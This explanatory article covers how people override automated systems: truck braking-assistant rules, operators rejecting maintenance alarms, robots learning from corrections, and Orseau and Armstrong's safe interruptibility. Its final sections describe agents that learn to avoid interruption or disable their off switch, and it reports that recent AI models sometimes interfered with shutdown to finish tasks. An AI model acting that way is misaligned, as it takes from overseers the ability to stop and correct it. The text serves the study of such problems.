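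Under the older version of the international rules for these assistants, UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), an assistant that the driver has switched off can stay off until she next starts the engine. EU law lets her drive for four and a half hours without a break, so at 80 km/h she could cover 360 kilometres without protection. Under the new version, the assistant switches itself back on after 15 minutes, which is 20 kilometres at that speed.

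Germany first proposed that the assistant switch back on as soon as the truck exceeded 30 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a motorway, this would have allowed hardly any interruption. The vehicle manufacturers' association OICA instead proposed 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 km/h. If the 15 minutes had restarted whenever the truck slowed down, the assistant could have stayed off through hours of stop-and-go traffic, where a truck is especially likely to meet a stationary queue. A time limit that doesn't depend on speed avoids both problems.

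The new version has been in force since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*, but it was optional for manufacturers at first. BMDV says it has applied to new vehicle types since September 2025 and will apply to all new vehicles from September 2028. Trucks already on the road can keep the old switch.

A driver who wants to tailgate could press the button every 15 minutes, or 36 times in a nine-hour driving day. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the design could make frequent use harder. The assistant might, for instance, allow only two interruptions an hour. A driver with a faulty sensor would then have to put up with false braking until she reached a workshop, so the limit should come with a way to report the fault.

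### When to make a change permanent

Herrmann sees a reason to reconfigure the assistant if a driver presses the button at every motorway entrance. He suggests that it could use location data to suppress the braking there and give a clear warning in the cab. The driver would no longer have to press the button, but would also lose the protection at places where cars merge and traffic often brakes. A safer, narrower change would be for the assistant to react less strongly to a car that pulls in ahead and accelerates away, but still brake for a stationary one.

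The number of interventions is hard to interpret without knowing how often the situation occurred. Twenty interventions at a motorway entrance are a strong sign of a bad setting if the driver has passed it 25 times, but not if she has passed it 2,000 times. It also matters whether the interventions all have the same cause. Herrmann thinks an intervention is enough if a car occasionally parks too close to an unprotected tree, but a lasting change makes sense if the parking space is near the driver's home and she uses it daily.

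In predictive maintenance, an operator can test a change before making it permanent. Suppose a program raises an alarm when the pressure in a pump fluctuates by more than 0.40 bar, and an operator thinks one alarm is false. She rejects it, which is the lowest of Herrmann's six levels of intervention, and keeps a spare pump ready. If the pump keeps running without trouble, she may want to raise the threshold. Herrmann proposes that she first look up past cases in which the alarm was right and check whether the program would still have raised it at the higher threshold.

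The following invented figures show what she might find in a year's records. Each false alarm leads to a €300 inspection, and each missed failure costs €20,000.

| Threshold | Alarms | Failing pumps detected | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 bar | 50 | 10 of 10 | 40 | €12,000 |
| 0.45 bar | 30 | 10 of 10 | 20 | €6,000 |
| 0.50 bar | 18 | 9 of 10 | 9 | €22,700 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest. The highest one misses a single failure, which costs more than the threshold saves. But ten failures are a small sample, and a threshold that misses one failing pump in five would still detect all ten about 11 per cent of the time. The operator should therefore try the new value for a limited period and keep the spare pump at hand.

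The records can also mislead her. If the workshop replaces a pump after an alarm and throws the old one away, nobody learns whether it would have failed. So every alarm that people act on looks correct, and only the ones they reject can be shown to be false. To find out, the workshop would have to open at least some of the replaced pumps and record what it finds.

A useful log entry includes the sensor readings, the threshold in force, what the machine proposed, who overruled it and why, when the intervention ended and how things turned out. Herrmann wants employees to add their reasons as comments. The company should also keep every earlier version of the settings, since a customer may return a defective part weeks later and ask how the machine was running when it made the part.

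Herrmann wants people to make the final decision on a lasting change, even if the system proposed the change. People who often intervene should have a say, because they know the problem best. The company then has to tell everyone who uses the machine about the change, since an intervention that worked under the old settings may have a different effect under the new ones.

### Why workers need their company's backing

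A worker who rejects an alarm, like someone who presses an emergency stop, can expect blame if she is wrong and little credit if she is right. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject a machine's output only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions.

Two German car factories illustrate the problem. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes the first, a chassis division with about 1,500 employees that was introducing predictive maintenance. Interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner, together with company documents, yielded 77 challenges. In the test phase, the program raised many false alarms. An operator had to inspect the plant after each one, so operators began to collect the warnings and decide which were urgent.

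The managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the program because they feared that other employees would manipulate the thresholds to avoid maintenance work. The plant operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to know their peculiarities. Both concerns are reasonable, since the person who knows a pump best also has to repair it, even on weekends.

Herrmann describes an alternative that addresses both. The operators try out a change, and a team that includes their foremen and the specialised workshops reviews past cases and decides whether to keep the change. The team draws on more knowledge than a few key users have. But it can settle such matters informally, and then managers may no longer be able to tell who changed what, so the team would have to record its decisions.

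The second factory mainly built small commercial vehicles and employed about 15,000 people. There the company introduced predictive maintenance from the top down and wanted to control all its robots from headquarters. This decision alone required a lot of coordination and led to many technical problems, some of them expensive. The evidence comes from 28 interviews with engineers, production workers and maintenance staff, and from group discussions and observations at work.

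Backing means the company defines in advance what an employee may try and accepts the consequences if it goes wrong. She might be allowed to ignore an alarm if a spare pump is ready and a failure would stop only one machine, but have to consult the team if it could stop the whole line. She also needs time to inspect the pump before she disagrees with the alarm, which she may not have if 15 others are waiting. Neither case study measured whether workers with such backing reject more false alarms, or whether they also reject more correct ones.

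Herrmann's account of a pump manufacturer shows how a company can learn from alarms without giving up control. A learning program looks for unusual readings from customers' pumps, and service technicians and data analysts work out together what caused each one. If they find a real problem, they add a rule for it to a conventional program. When the rule triggers an alarm, the technicians can look up why.

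### Robots that learn from corrections

Some robots learn directly from people's corrections, without anyone writing a rule. Michael Kelly and colleagues at Stanford University published HG-DAgger, one such method, in 2019. For a robot arm that has to push a plug into a socket, it works as follows.

1. A person steers the arm through the task several times. Engineers train a model to predict her command from the camera image.

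2. The arm tries the task by itself while she watches.

3. When the plug drifts off course, she takes over and steers it back. The computer stores each image together with the command she gave.

4. She lets go, and the arm continues.

5. The engineers add the corrections to the original demonstrations and train the model again. They repeat the steps until she rarely has to intervene.

The corrections are valuable because they cover situations missing from the demonstrations. A skilled person rarely lets the plug slip, so the arm learns little from her demonstrations about what to do when it slips. Even if the arm makes a mistake in only 1 per cent of its steps, about 63 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step task will contain at least one mistake.

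A robot trained this way can only imitate, so it may copy a person's clumsy movements along with the good ones. In 2025, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a method in *Science Robotics* that combines corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a reward for success. Their robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, they succeeded nearly every time, whereas robots that only imitated people succeeded in about half of their attempts and took 1.8 times as long. People intervened often early in training and hardly at all by the end.

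A learning robot can turn a temporary intervention into a lasting change unless its designers prevent it. Suppose a worker guides a robot arm around a ladder that is there only for the day. If engineers train the arm on this correction, it may still make the detour next month. The worker could mark each correction as temporary or permanent, and the engineers could test the retrained arm on old tasks before releasing it.

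The robot can also misinterpret a correction. When someone pushes down on a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to bring it closer to the table, the push will probably tilt the cup a little too, and the robot might infer that the person prefers tilted cups. In 2018, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues tested a simple remedy, in which the robot updates its estimate of only the one preference that the push most likely concerned, in this case the cup's height.

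Too much help can distort learning as well. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions in which the person more or less finishes the task, because the program then overestimates how promising the situation was before the person stepped in. In the worst case, it learns to get into trouble and wait for help.

### When a machine learns to avoid interruption

The opposite problem is a machine that learns to avoid being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person wanted to keep it dry but has taught it to neglect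 the more important job. A robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. The warehouse robot, for example, would learn only from dry days.

Their own solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Let π be the robot's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let π_INT be the policy it has to follow when someone interrupts it, such as "stop moving". I indicates whether there is a call for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys the call. The robot then acts according to

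θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Orseau and Armstrong call the policy π safely interruptible if, for every kind of interruption, there is a way to raise θ towards 1 over time so that π, despite the interruptions, eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without them. In other words, the robot should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether a robot passes depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep a table of values, Q, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, the program moves its estimate towards a new target. With r for the reward just received and γ for a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards, the targets are

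Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

In a simplified version of the warehouse, going outside earns 0, carrying a box then earns 1, a forced stop earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often people stop the robot, because its update always uses the value of the best available next action. Sorting is worth only 0.6, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa's update also includes the forced stops. If they happen half the time, going outside is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than sorting, so the robot stays inside.

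Sarsa needs only a small change to pass the test. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified version, Safe-Sarsa, calculates the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible if the number of possible situations is finite and the robot keeps trying every action in each of them.

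The second condition conflicts with the rules for emergency stops. If people always stop the robot at the same point, it never learns what happens beyond that point, so θ has to stay below 1 while the robot is learning. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a situation. After 100 visits, the robot would ignore one stop command in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. An emergency stop has to work every time, so it must bypass the learning program, and the proof then no longer covers the places where people always use the emergency stop. This hardly matters at the edge of a loading ramp, where nobody wants the robot to explore further.

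Whether a program learns to avoid interruption also depends on how it is interrupted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one in which the program can press a button that disables its own interruption. A safe program would be indifferent to interruptions and leave the button alone. According to the paper, Q-learning meets this standard when a person overrides the program's action, but not when the interruption only holds the program in place. The program then treats being held in place as a property of its environment and learns to avoid it like any other obstacle.

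When several machines learn alongside each other, interrupting one can also affect what the others learn. If a passenger often brakes an automated car, the car behind may learn to keep an unnecessarily large distance. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore extends the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of machines.

In recent tests, AI models controlling computers or robots have sometimes interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task.

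People sometimes want a machine to anticipate an interruption rather than be indifferent to it. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that someone switches off every night at two o'clock. If it acts as if nobody will interrupt it, it might pick up a heavy load at one minute to two. It should expect the shutdown and put the load down in time, without trying to prevent the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different solution.
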